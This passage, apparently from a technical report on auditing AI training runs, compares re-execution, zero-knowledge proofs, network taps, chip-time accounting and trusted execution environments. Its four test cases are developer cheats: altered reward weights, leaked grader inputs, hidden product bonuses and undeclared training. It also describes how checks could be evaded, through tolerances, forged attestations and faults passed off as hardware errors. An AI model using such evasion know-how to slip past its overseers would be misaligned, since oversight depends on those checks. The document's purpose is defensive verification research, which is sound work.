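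The researchers state that their protocol "does not apply to online or reinforcement learning", because the data doesn't exist in advance. The problem it addresses also arises in reinforcement learning. A developer that wants its model to mention a product could generate 16 responses to each prompt but train on only eight, keeping correct answers that mention the product and incorrect ones that don't. Training on the disclosed reward would then favour mentioning the product without any hidden bonus, even though every recorded response comes from the policy and every reward and update is correct.

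Part of the seed method could still help. The developer could commit to the prompts and the reward configuration, then use their combined hash as the seed for the prompt order and for sampling. If the rollout engine is exactly repeatable, the checkpoint and the seed determine every response, so the auditor can regenerate a few groups and check whether the developer left any responses out. If it isn't, the auditor would have to rely on the log of discarded responses. INTELLECT-2 uses a simpler version to stop workers from choosing easy problems. It derives the choice of prompts from the worker's address, the training step and the number of responses already submitted.

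### Storage and computing costs

The storage needed is roughly the number of steps divided by k, times the size of a checkpoint. A policy with 70 billion parameters might need 12 bytes per parameter for its weights and Adam's two running averages, or 840 gigabytes per checkpoint. A run of 1,000 steps with a checkpoint every ten would then need 84 terabytes, which would cost about $1,700 a month at the earlier price of two cents per gigabyte. Saving every step would cost ten times as much. By comparison, the token probabilities for the example run take about 131 gigabytes.

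Re-executing ten segments of ten steps repeats a tenth of the updates. If updates account for 30 percent of the run's computing cost and generating responses for the other 70 percent, this adds about 3 percent, or $30,000 for a run that cost a million dollars. Rescoring all 409,600 episodes in those segments with the 25-criterion grader from the previous section would add about $9,400.

Making the updates repeatable could cost more than checking them. Xia and colleagues found that it increased training time on models with 7 billion parameters by 13 percent for texts of 512 tokens and 50 percent for texts of 2,048. That would add about $40,000 to $150,000 to the $300,000 spent on updates. The responses in the example run are longer, at 8,000 tokens, so the overhead might be higher, although some of the newer methods described earlier are faster. The developer pays this overhead for the whole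 run, even if the auditor checks only a small part.

The auditor also needs 11 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the 840 gigabytes, and few outside auditors have such a cluster. As *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* points out, developers are also unlikely to hand over their training data, weights and settings. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust.

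### The four test cases

In the *changed weight* case, re-execution solves the problem that the log alone could not. If the logging function recalculated the rewards with a weight of 0.2, repeating the update with those rewards doesn't reproduce the recorded checkpoint. If the log contains the rewards that the trainer used, the repeated update matches the checkpoint, and a regression on the log gives the weight of 0.02. Since the wrong weight applied throughout the run, re-executing one segment should be enough if the checkpoints can be compared exactly. If it applied in only a tenth of the segments, the auditor would need to re-execute about 29 randomly chosen segments for a 95 percent chance of finding it.

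The *leaked input* doesn't cause a mismatch when the auditor repeats the update with the recorded rewards, because the trainer used those rewards. To find the leak, the auditor still has to inspect the grader inputs or rescore the responses without the leaked field. A matching update shows that the scores affected by the leak reached the weights, so the developer can't claim that it filtered them out before training.

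If the recorded rewards include the *hidden term*, the re-executed update also matches the original, and the auditor still has to find the bonus by checking the log and rescoring episodes. If someone added the bonus after the software wrote the log, exact re-execution is very effective, because a single step covers 4,096 episodes and has a 98 percent chance of including at least one with the bonus. Finding the same bonus by drawing individual episodes took about 3,000 draws, and that method would have failed here because the logged rewards are correct. If re-execution allows a tolerance of 5 percent, the auditor would probably miss the bonus.

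The undeclared steps break the chain, because the last recorded checkpoint no longer matches the released model. To restore the match, the developer has to either record the extra training or disguise it as an ordinary segment, and the disguise fails if the auditor re-executes that segment. As with signed checkpoints, outsiders can't check the match if the model is available only through the developer's servers.

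## Zero-knowledge proofs and outside observation of the computation

Many developers will refuse to give an auditor the checkpoints, episodes and settings needed to re-execute a training step. A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer keep these private and send the auditor a short file that shows the step was computed correctly. Producing the file takes far more computation than the step itself. The proof covers only the computation it describes, so the auditor needs other evidence about what else the developer's chips were doing.

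### How a zero-knowledge proof works

For one training step, the public part of the claim can be as small as three hashes, of the starting checkpoint, the reward configuration and the resulting checkpoint. The private part, called the witness, contains the model's weights, the episodes, the reward weights and every intermediate result. A valid proof shows that the developer knows private values that match the hashes and produce the second checkpoint from the first, without revealing anything else about those values.

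The developer writes the computation as a long list of equations. In the worked example, one equation sets a response's reward equal to the weighted sum of its three scores, and another sets the hash of the reward weights and their salt equal to the published commitment. The developer commits to all the intermediate values, and random numbers then determine where the equations are tested.

Checking a computation with a random test can take much less work than repeating it. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying the matrix A = (1 2; 3 4) by B = (5 6; 7 8) gives C = (19 22; 43 50). The auditor picks a random vector r, say (2, 3), and compares A(Br) with Cr. Both are (104, 236), so the claim passes. If the developer had put 23 in place of 22, the first entry of Cr would be 107 and the claim would fail. For matrices with n rows and columns, the test takes about n² multiplications instead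 of n³, and a false C passes only if multiplying by r happens to remove the error. The auditor sees the matrices in this example, whereas zero-knowledge systems run similar tests on committed values and mask the answers.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that every step of the run used the same reward weights, or that the length weight lies between 0.1 and 0.3, without revealing the exact numbers. With only a plain commitment, the developer has to reveal the weights before anyone can check them against the run.

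But a hidden configuration can contain a fourth term that rewards product mentions, and the proof is still valid if the run follows that configuration exactly. An auditor who wants to check a disclosed formula should therefore require the complete formula to be a public part of the claim, and let the developer hide only the model's weights and the episodes.

### What existing systems prove

The published system closest to an audit of weight updates is for fine-tuning on fixed texts. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof that a declared training program, applied to batches from a committed dataset, turned a public starting model into the released weights. The program includes the loss, the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and other settings. Each step's proof covers the forward pass (which computes the model's output), the backward pass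 and the optimiser's update. The software combines these proofs into one of 4 to 6 megabytes, which a verifier checks in under 0.2 seconds.

The proof compares the settings used in the computation with a hash published before training. If the reward weights were among those settings, a developer that committed to a length weight of 0.2 and trained with 0.02 couldn't produce a valid proof.

Two simplifications make the system practical to run. It trains only small added matrices, called LoRA adapters, and leaves the original weights fixed. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. The system also replaces floating-point numbers with whole-number multiples of a small unit. With 14 binary places, the unit is 1/16,384, and 0.2 becomes 3,277/16,384, or about 0.20001. The proof accepts any result within a stated tolerance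 of the declared update, so a developer could push the weights slightly in one direction at every step, as a developer could under approximate re-execution.

Proving a step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds with texts of 2,048 tokens. At that speed, proving a run of 1,000 steps one at a time would take five to nine hours. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists the model's size as not reported, so these times are hard to apply to other runs.

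Akgül and colleagues also sketch a version for training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with a KL term. Those pairs exist before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses during training, so further proofs would be needed to show that the policy generated the recorded responses and that the graders gave the recorded scores.

A newer system, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), instead proves a checkpoint's score on a test, although the "PoT" in its name stands for "proof of training". The auditor first chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts a text. The developer then commits to a checkpoint before the auditor reveals the test texts, so the developer can't tune the checkpoint to them. Finally, the developer proves the checkpoint's score on those texts.

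The proof leaves out the backward pass and the optimiser, so the computation it requires doesn't depend on the length of the training run. Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, using texts of 512 tokens. These times cover only the model's main operations, which the researchers measured separately. For comparison, Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that proves real training steps in about 15 minutes each on a small image classifier.

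A checkpoint's score on a test text is weak evidence of which reward was used to train it. Policies trained with length weights of 0.2 and 0.02 could predict the text equally well, and a checkpoint trained on fixed texts might match them. An auditor could choose a more specific test, such as comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the same sentence with two different product names. A much higher probability for one name would be a reason to look for a hidden bonus in the reward, but it wouldn't prove there was one, because the difference could come from earlier training texts.

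### Where the cost comes from

Xia and colleagues attribute the computational overhead to four causes. Proofs use exact arithmetic on large whole numbers, while AI chips are built for fast, low-precision arithmetic. The witness includes every intermediate value, so it is much larger than the model. The developer has to commit to the whole witness, and also has to move it in and out of memory. The software allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total for one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion parameters, and it can run on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because it processes one layer at a time.

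The survey cites proving times of 122 to 249 seconds per step for VeriLoRA, another system that proves LoRA updates, on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. This is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. The survey also measured VeriLoRA on a 7-billion-parameter model with texts of different lengths. Proving facts about the fixed weights took about 11.5 seconds at every length tested. Proving facts about the intermediate values took 6.2 seconds with 64 tokens and 54.6 seconds with 2,048.

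This is a problem for reinforcement learning, where responses are often long. A step in the example run has 4,096 episodes of 8,000 tokens, or about 33 million tokens. The survey lists zkLLM as needing 803 seconds to prove a forward pass over 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, one GPU would need about 150 days to prove the forward pass for a single step, without the backward pass or update. In a blog post that was not peer reviewed, the vendor Attestable claims 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model, which would shorten this to about a week.

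Sampling helps here as much as it does with rescoring. Suppose the preference grader is a 13-billion-parameter model that scores a 2,048-token input in one forward pass. At zkLLM's speed, proving its scores for 3,000 random episodes would take 28 GPUs about a day. The auditor could then confirm the scores without seeing the responses or having a copy of the grader.

### Proving samples of a large run

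*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a design in which the developer trains on GPUs as usual and later proves only the parts of the training that the auditor selects.

Before training, the developer publishes

h = H(H(specification) ∥ root(dataset) ∥ root(starting weights))

where H is a hash function, ∥ joins values and each root is a Merkle root. The specification describes one full training step, including every operation, number format and random seed. The auditor then picks random examples from the dataset, and the developer trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the specification. This ties the specification to a program that really runs.

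During training, software computes Merkle roots for six sets of intermediate values in each layer at every step. Once the developer can no longer change these roots, the auditor chooses a step, a set of values and some random entries in it. The developer reloads the saved weights, repeats the step and feeds the results to a checking program. The program confirms that the values belong to the published roots and that each selected output follows from its inputs. The program runs in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces a proof that the program ran correctly, so the auditor receives the proof but not the values.

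The program cannot use the quick matrix test described earlier because it checks the same rounded arithmetic that the GPU performed. Computing A(Br) and Cr involves adding numbers in different orders, so the results round differently even when C is correct. The program has to recalculate individual entries of C instead. If it checks 4,605 random entries, it would miss an error affecting 1 percent of C's entries about once in 10²⁰ attempts. If the error affected only 0.01 percent of entries, the program would miss it 63 percent of the time.

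Most of the design's cost figures are estimates.

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making training repeatable | 1.6–8.2% more time | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with 8 GPUs |
| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% | Estimated for improved code; the existing version adds 1.6–3.3% |
| Total for a 405-billion-parameter model | About 2–10% | Estimated by adding the two items above |
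| Proving one sampled step at that size | 26 trillion constraints | Estimated; about 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs at the assumed speed |
| Proof of concept | About 36 months | Estimated |

The total depends on the assumption that a measurement on eight GPUs holds for a cluster of thousands. It also excludes a common way of splitting each layer across several GPUs, for which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues still need a fast, repeatable method. The 36 months depend on progress on 13 open problems. According to the paper, nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a full language model in the GPU's own arithmetic. The paper's target for a first demonstration is a model with just a million parameters, and if that fails, the protocol would need to be redesigned.

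### Extending the design to reinforcement learning

The design covers pretraining of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. It leaves reinforcement learning as an open problem because the policy generates its own training data.

According to the paper's appendix, an extension would require the developer to commit to the random seeds used for sampling, so that a proof can confirm that each recorded response is the one the checkpoint and seed produce. The specification would identify the reference model used for the KL penalty and include any reward given by fixed rules. A trained reward model would need its own commitment and verified training run. The proof would also have to check whether clipping applied to each sampled token. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with rule-based rewards for mathematics and code, which would leave out the preference score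 in the worked example. The appendix entry doesn't estimate the computation required or discuss tool outputs or asynchronous training.

Proving the reward formula would add almost no computation. Based on the paper's figures, linking the 12,288 component scores in one step of the example run to their Merkle root takes about 18 million constraints, and calculating the 4,096 rewards and advantages takes roughly 3 million more. At the paper's assumed speed, one GPU could prove all of this in under half a minute, so there is no need to sample the arithmetic. Since the auditor already knows the disclosed formula, this proof could be useful long before anyone can prove a full update.

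Proving the scores is much harder, even for some rule-based graders. Comparing an answer with a stored solution takes little computation, but software tests that run for two minutes on four cores may execute about 500 billion instructions. At one constraint per instruction, a GPU would need more than five days to prove a single episode.

### Observing the network

A proof can show that the declared run is a valid computation, but not that it took place on the developer's cluster or that no other run took place there. The auditor can monitor the network for evidence of either.

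A network tap copies the signals passing through a cable. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, taps owned by the auditor hash the traffic between machines during training. The developer must later show that the specified computation would have sent exactly that traffic. Network cards with signed software could hash the traffic instead on existing clusters, but the auditor would then have to trust hardware attestation.

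The taps miss traffic between GPUs inside the same machine. The communication software has no fixed public format for encoding a model's values as bytes on the cable, so engineers would have to create one. The taps would also have to hash at least 400 gigabits per second on each link.

Traffic to the graders is much lighter because it is mostly text. All the responses in the example run total about 131 gigabytes, which a 400-gigabit link can carry in less than three seconds. If the graders run on separate machines, a tap on their connection could record what they received without relying on the trainer's log. The auditor would need the encryption keys to match the traffic to episodes, and would have to confirm that the trainer had no other route to the graders.

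Taps could also cover every connection into and out of a cluster, and the developer could be required to explain all the traffic. A secretly trained model would then have to leave through a monitored cable or on a physical disk. But explaining traffic by recomputing it would require the developer to make its whole software stack produce repeatable results, and to check this again after every update. Legitimate work would also be subject to this requirement, which gives developers a reason to move that work to unmonitored chips.

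Hardware faults can also cause false alarms. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that faulty hardware would silently corrupt between 100 and 1,000 calculations in a training run for a 405-billion-parameter model. If auditors treated every mismatch as cheating, they would constantly accuse honest developers. A developer could also disguise deliberate changes as hardware errors, especially if auditors had got used to dismissing them. Auditors and developers would have to agree beforehand on a normal fault rate and on how to investigate anything above it.

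### Accounting for chip time

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed checking the chips themselves for undeclared training. Software built into each chip would save part of the model's weights at random moments and store their hash. For every hash, the developer would have to supply a training record that leads to those weights, so the evidence that no forbidden run took place would come partly from proof of the runs that did. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips for unexplained hashes and signs of tampering, and supply-chain records would show how many chips the developer owns.

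The method works best for very large runs. Suppose a developer owns 10,000 chips and uses 100 of them for three days of undeclared training. If each chip saves its weights once every ten days on average, the paper's suggested rate, the chance that one of those 100 chips saved anything is

1 − e^(−0.1 × 3) = 26%

Only about 0.26 percent of the developer's chips would hold evidence, so inspectors would have to examine roughly 890 to have a 90 percent chance of finding some. With one save per day, they would need to examine about 240. According to the proposal, some chips would also be exempt because they do other work, and many of the chips already sold may be impossible to locate.

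An auditor can also compare the available chip time with the declared work. A thousand chips provide 720,000 chip-hours in 30 days. Suppose the example run took 240,000 chip-hours, or 240 per step, and that the run and other declared work together account for 98 percent of the available time. The remaining 14,400 chip-hours are enough for 60 undeclared steps. The developer could make time for more by overstating how long the declared jobs took, so the auditor should time some of them independently. These checks do not cover chips the developer rents elsewhere.

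An auditor can also check whether a machine has room for another model by filling its memory with random data and then asking for randomly chosen pieces at short notice. Local memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another machine takes 1,000 to 2,000. Prompt, correct answers show that the data was in local memory, leaving no space for another model at that moment.

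### The four test cases

In the *changed weight* case, the public formula has a length weight of 0.2, but the run used 0.02. A proof of the full update would fail because of this mismatch, but no such proof exists yet for reinforcement learning. A proof of the reward arithmetic alone would detect the change only if the committed rewards were the ones the trainer used. A zkLLMPoT score would not show which weight the run used.

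A zero-knowledge proof can make the *leaked input* harder to find. If the claim specifies which fields the grader may receive and the proof covers the assembly of the grader's input, any extra field makes the proof fail. But if the committed program contains the same leak, the proof succeeds, and the auditor can't see the reasoning in the inputs because the proof hides them. A tap on the connection to the grader would preserve evidence of the leak, but somebody would still have to inspect a sample of the traffic.

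The *hidden term* violates a public formula if the bonus is in the reward code. But if a separate service adds the bonus to the preference score, a proof that takes this score as given will still succeed. The proof therefore also has to include the disclosed grader. The auditor needs proofs for about 3,000 random episodes, as many as rescoring required.

In the *undeclared steps* case, a proof of the recorded run ends at the last recorded checkpoint, and the released model has a different hash. If users can reach the model only through the developer's servers, the auditor can submit ordinary-looking questions and afterwards request proof that the answers came from the recorded checkpoint. The developer can't produce this proof if the extra training changed the answers. At zkLLM's speed, proving takes about 13 minutes per forward pass for a model with 13 billion parameters. Chip records may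 show when and where the extra training happened, but 20 steps on the developer's own machines would fit easily into the unexplained 2 percent of the month.

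## Trusted execution environments

Since zero-knowledge proofs of a full training run are not yet feasible, a developer can instead run the software in a trusted execution environment (TEE). This is an area of a processor that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, can't read or change. The processor can sign a report, called an attestation, of which software the TEE loaded. An auditor who trusts the processor can use the attestation to check what the developer ran without seeing the model or the episodes.

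### How attestation works

On recent server processors, a TEE is usually a confidential virtual machine, a complete virtual computer with encrypted memory. As it starts, the hardware and firmware hash the software loaded into it to produce a value called the measurement.

The auditor then sends a long random number, the challenge. The processor signs the measurement and the challenge together, using a key that its manufacturer has certified. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for the auditor: the signature must lead back to the manufacturer's certificate, the measurement must match the expected one, and the challenge must be the one just sent. Without a fresh challenge, the developer could reuse an old report from when the machine did run the disclosed software.

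To find the expected measurement, the auditor builds the software from the disclosed code and hashes the result. This works only if every build produces identical files. A build tool that writes the current date into a file would change the hash even though the code is the same.

### Getting the settings into the report

If the training program reads its reward weights from a file on an ordinary disk, the measurement covers the program but not the file. The auditor then receives the same valid report whether the length weight is 0.2 or 0.02.

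The developer can fix this by building the configuration into the measured software. Changing a weight then changes the measurement, but every amendment during the run requires a new build and a restart. Alternatively, the program can hash the configuration when it loads it and put the hash in the report, which has a small field for such data:

field = H(challenge ∥ H(configuration) ∥ H(starting checkpoint))

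The hardware shows only that the measured program supplied this value. The auditor has to read the program's code to confirm that the program hashes the settings it uses. If the program hashes the file and later reads it from disk again, the machine's owner can swap the file in between. The program should therefore copy the file into protected memory once, then hash and use that copy. The file also has to be the fully resolved configuration described earlier, or values typed at launch could be missing from the report.

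Training data is often too large to copy into protected memory. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) leaves the data on an ordinary disk and hashes each record as the program reads it. Training software usually reads records in random order, so the hashes are combined in a way that gives the same result in any order. The attestation report can therefore be used to verify which records the program used but not their order, which can also influence training.

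### The whole run inside

The most complete design puts the trainer, the rollout engine and the graders inside confidential processors and GPUs. Chantasantitam and colleagues built a system of this kind for language models with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. It hashes the input datasets, models and settings, as well as the results, and adds a second report from the GPU showing that it is running in confidential mode. Keeping these records added less than 11 percent to the time of common operations, apparently compared with running them in confidential mode without the records.

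Hardware support for confidential training on several GPUs is recent. In August 2025, NVIDIA (2025) listed its B200 for confidential use only as a single GPU. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for a later product also list the B200 for use in groups, and NVIDIA describes support for up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs with encrypted links between them. Eight of the older H100 or H200 GPUs can also work together, but in a mode that leaves those links unencrypted, according to an NVIDIA summary. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* adds the newer Rubin platform to the supported hardware.

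*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares ordinary and confidential training on one machine with eight B200s. Asad and Grunseid both work at the company Confidential.ai.

| Model | Ordinary step | Confidential step | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
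| 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

They attribute all the extra time to encrypting traffic between GPUs, because calculations within each GPU took about as long as before. Their main figure of 10 to 13 percent excludes the 8-bit run.

In reinforcement learning, the slowdown in generating responses matters even more, and it depends heavily on the software. A rollout engine normally copies each new token to the main processor while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, the encrypted copy has to finish first, so the GPU waits. Asad and Grunseid measured throughput losses of 34 to 39 percent from this wait on a single GPU. After they moved the copying to a background process, the loss fell below 1 percent. With eight GPUs and a large model, it was about 3 percent for answers of 2,048 tokens.

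*The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that the same engine lost about 10 percent of its performance on NVIDIA's RTX Pro 6000 and 26 percent on the much faster B300. Calculations on the B300 ran at almost exactly their normal speed, so a faster GPU spends a larger share of its time waiting for encrypted transfers. NVIDIA's claim of up to 98 percent of normal performance applies to generation and is realistic only with well-adapted software.

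If generation accounts for 70 percent of a run's computing cost and updates for 30 percent, as assumed earlier, a 3 percent loss in generation and 13 percent slower updates add about 6 percent to the cost, or $60,000 on a million-dollar run. With the unadapted engine, the increase would be between $400,000 and $490,000. The developer would also lose some of its usual tools for finding slow code, because confidential mode switches off detailed GPU profiling.

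The slowdown is less certain for large runs, which need many machines. NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network, so the data has to pass through the main processor at both ends. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect. In a rough estimate for a policy with 70 billion parameters that fits on one eight-GPU machine, with copies on other machines, each GPU sends and receives about 35 gigabytes to average the gradients. At the encrypted transfer speeds in their paper, 3.5 to 10 gigabytes per second, this takes 7 to 20 seconds. The example run takes about 14 minutes per step on a thousand GPUs, so one exchange per step would add 1 or 2 percent. A policy too large for one machine would have to exchange data between machines at every layer, which could add far more time.

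Confidential mode can also make re-execution harder. It prevents the switch between GPUs from sending the same data to several of them at once, so some kernels fall back to a different method. If that method adds numbers in another order, an auditor with ordinary GPUs may be unable to repeat the run bit for bit.

### Only the reward service inside

A developer can avoid most of these drawbacks by putting only the reward service in a TEE. The service creates a signing key when it starts and includes the public half in its attestation. It then signs every reward it issues, so anyone can check that the reward came from the measured code and settings.

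Bicakci designed a similar service for grant applications but did not build or test it. A language model in a TEE grades each application, and the service signs the hashes of the input and output along with the measurement of the model, scoring guide and prompt. For a training run, each signed record would contain the run and request numbers, the hashes of the response and grader input, the component scores, and the total. At an assumed 50 microseconds per signature, signing all 4.1 million rewards in the example run would take less than four minutes. Language-model graders would need confidential GPUs, but many need only one.

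The trainer could still ignore these rewards, as with the separate grading service described earlier. The auditor needs several more pieces of evidence to establish that the rewards were used to compute the updates.

| What the auditor has to establish | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The service graded the same text that the trainer used | The response hash in the signed record matches the training batch |
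| The stated version of the policy wrote the response | Fingerprints of the policy's internal values, or regenerated responses |
| The developer didn't request extra rewards and keep the convenient ones | Request numbers without gaps, each matched to an episode or a logged discard |
| The trainer used the signed rewards with the disclosed normalisation and KL coefficient | Re-execution of randomly chosen updates |
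| The updates led to the released model | A continuous chain of checkpoint hashes |

Request numbers matter because a model grader's scores can vary. A developer could have the same response graded five times and use the highest score, and all five signatures would be genuine. The numbering also has to continue across restarts. Otherwise, the developer could restore an earlier saved state of the service and reuse numbers. Posting the latest number to a public log at regular intervals would expose this.

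### A trusted core that checks ordinary GPUs

Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, use a TEE on an ordinary server processor to supervise a GPU with no protection of its own. They designed the system for differentially private training, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a model. The training software caps the gradient from each example and adds random noise to the average. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company has a reason to leave it out and claim to have added it, much as a developer might misreport a reward weight.

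The TEE keeps the authoritative copy of the model's weights and the optimiser's state. At each step, the GPU calculates the average of the capped gradients and sends it to the TEE. The TEE then draws a secret random number, which it uses to decide whether to check the step. To check a step, the TEE recalculates the gradient from the same batch and compares the two. The TEE adds the noise and updates the weights, then sends the GPU the random seed for the noise so that the GPU can make the same update to its own copy.

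The GPU continues training while the checks run in the background. The TEE issues a certificate for the final model only if all the checks succeed.

A TEE that checks each step with a probability of 10 percent has a 99.5 percent chance of catching at least one of 50 false gradients, but only a 10 percent chance of catching a false gradient if there is just one. Ge and colleagues accept this because, in their tests, fewer than 50 false steps did little to improve the model's accuracy. That finding applies to attempts to avoid the noise, so it doesn't show that 50 steps with a false reward would be harmless.

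The processor and the GPU round differently, so the TEE has to allow small discrepancies. To stop a developer from exploiting this tolerance over many steps, Ge and colleagues add up the discrepancies on the steps they check and stop the run if the total exceeds a threshold. Since the developer doesn't know which steps are checked, the total also gives a statistical bound on the discrepancies in the unchecked steps. The threshold is suited to one combination of hardware and software and one run length.

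The researchers tested the system by fine-tuning two small language models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, on a single GPU. Checking a tenth of the steps added 4.4 to 14.9 percent to the time of ordinary differentially private training. Checking 15 percent of them added as much as 30.2 percent, because the server processor could no longer keep up with the GPU. The researchers estimated from a few timed steps that running all the training in the TEE without a GPU would have taken 8.0 to 9.2 times as long.

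For reinforcement learning, the TEE could calculate every reward and advantage, since the arithmetic takes very little time. The GPU would receive the advantages and return the gradient. The system would also need to check that the current policy generated the responses, and model graders would need their own protection.

Recalculating the gradients is the main obstacle. One step of the example run involves about 33 million tokens. A policy with 70 billion parameters needs 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations for one update, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. A server processor that performs 3 trillion operations per second would take 53 days to check a single step.

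A confidential machine with eight B200s could do the checking instead. At the speed Asad and Grunseid measured in confidential training, about 550 trillion operations per second on each GPU, one check would take around 52 minutes. If each step takes 14 minutes and a tenth of the steps are checked, a check would be due every 140 minutes on average, so one such machine could keep up with a thousand ordinary GPUs. This is only an estimate, and it leaves out the work of checking the responses, but it suggests that a developer wouldn't have to replace its whole cluster.

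### What happens after the software loads

An attestation describes the software when it was loaded, but an attacker may be able to change what the program does afterwards. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that widely used machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow have had security flaws that allow this. An attacker could use one to replace a model's weights after the program had hashed them, or to make another part of the program overwrite the result, and the attestation would still be valid. In a training run, an attacker could use the same technique to change the length weight in memory from 0.2 to 0.02 after the program had put the correct configuration hash in the report.

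The EVOLVE system records whether the requested operation produced the result. A modified compiler adds a check to nearly every instruction that writes to memory, and to every call whose destination is known only at run time. A small monitor in the virtual machine's firmware performs these checks. It blocks any attempt to alter the recorded input or the monitor's own records, and allows only the requested operation to write the output. The monitor keeps four flags, which show whether the operation started, whether it finished, whether all memory writes followed the rules, and whether all calls did. The final attestation includes the input, the output and the flags, and the auditor accepts the result only if all four flags are set.

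The EVOLVE tests used decision trees and small neural networks that classify data. The largest model took up 29 megabytes, compared with about 140 gigabytes for a policy with 70 billion parameters. On average, requests took 1.07 times as long for the decision trees and 2.13 times as long for the neural networks, and the slowest case took 3.73 times as long. All the tests were of inference, in which a finished model classifies an input, so they don't show how EVOLVE would perform in training.

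EVOLVE also runs only on the main processor and can't check what a GPU writes to its own memory. Extending it to GPUs would be difficult because NVIDIA's drivers need a full operating system, while EVOLVE is designed for programs that run without one.

EVOLVE might suit the arithmetic in a reward service better than a whole trainer. Each monitored write adds about half a microsecond, so if calculating one reward took 1,000 such writes, EVOLVE would add about two seconds to a step with 4,096 episodes. The monitor would help show that no other code in the TEE had changed the total. It wouldn't detect a mistake in the reward code, because that code is allowed to write the output.

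### Linking one report to the next

A long run produces many attestations, from different machines and at different times. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) shows how to connect attestations in a system that tests language models on safety benchmarks inside a TEE. In the first stage, the TEE can convert a model to a more compact format and sign the hashes of both versions. In the second, it runs the benchmark and signs the hashes of the compact model, the benchmark and the score. When a user later sends a question, the TEE that answers it includes the earlier attestations in its own attestation and will not load a model with the wrong hash.

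A training run could use the same structure. Each attestation would contain the hashes of the starting checkpoint, the reward configuration, the resulting checkpoint and the previous attestation. If the team changed a reward weight at step 1,200, the next attestation would have a new configuration hash, and the auditor could look for the signed amendment.

The last stage is especially useful when the developer doesn't publish the model's weights, because outsiders then have no files to hash and compare with a signed checkpoint. If the model runs in a TEE, users can check the attestation to confirm that their answers come from the final checkpoint of the audited run. Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on ordinary processors with an 8-billion-parameter model, so its overhead is a poor guide to the overhead of serving a large model on confidential GPUs.

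### Trusting the manufacturer, and the owner of the machine

Every attestation depends on the company that made the processor. The manufacturer has to design the isolation correctly, keep its certification keys safe and refuse to certify counterfeit devices. With confidential GPUs, the auditor usually has to trust two manufacturers, one for the CPU and one for the GPU.

Researchers with physical access to the machine have defeated protections of this kind. Someone who extracts a processor's signing key can produce valid attestations for software that never ran. The threat models for both systems by Chantasantitam and colleagues explicitly exclude physical attacks.

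This exclusion is more reasonable for a customer who rents a machine from a cloud company. The customer wants protection from the company's software and staff, and the company has little to gain from taking its own servers apart. A developer under audit has a reason to forge the result, and it may own the machines, control who enters the building and have months to work on a single processor. A flaw that only leaks secrets still matters because, although the developer already knows its own training data, a leaked signing key would let it fabricate evidence of a run that never happened.

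The developer could reduce this problem by training in another company's data centre, if the auditor trusts that company to keep the developer's staff away from the hardware. The auditor could also own the machine that runs the reward service or the trusted core. That would put the developer at risk instead, because an auditor with physical access might be able to extract the developer's episodes or model weights.

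Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same step on hardware from several manufacturers. For example, a reward service could run on both an Intel and an AMD processor, and the auditor could require matching results. A forger would then have to break the security of both processors, although a data thief would need to break only one. Duplicating the reward arithmetic would take very little compute, but duplicating a whole training run would roughly double the compute required.

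### The four test cases

In the *changed weight* case, an attestation that includes the configuration hash reveals that the length weight was changed from 0.2 to 0.02, because the hash doesn't match the disclosed configuration. If the program read the weight from a file outside the report, a valid attestation doesn't reveal the change. A signed reward service can calculate every reward with 0.2 while the trainer uses 0.02, so the auditor still has to re-execute some updates. With the trusted core, the false weight affects every update. If the tolerance is small enough to detect the difference, checking a tenth of the steps would miss it in fewer than one in 10,000 runs of 100 steps.

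The *leaked input* can go undetected in all three designs. If the measured code sends the policy's reasoning to the grader, the attestation correctly shows that this code ran. EVOLVE's flags would also be set, since the authorised program caused the leak. To find the leak, the auditor has to read the code or inspect the grader's inputs, which the signed hashes prevent the developer from replacing later. A service that accepts only the fields named in the disclosure would reject an extra field but wouldn't detect reasoning that the trainer had pasted into the answer.

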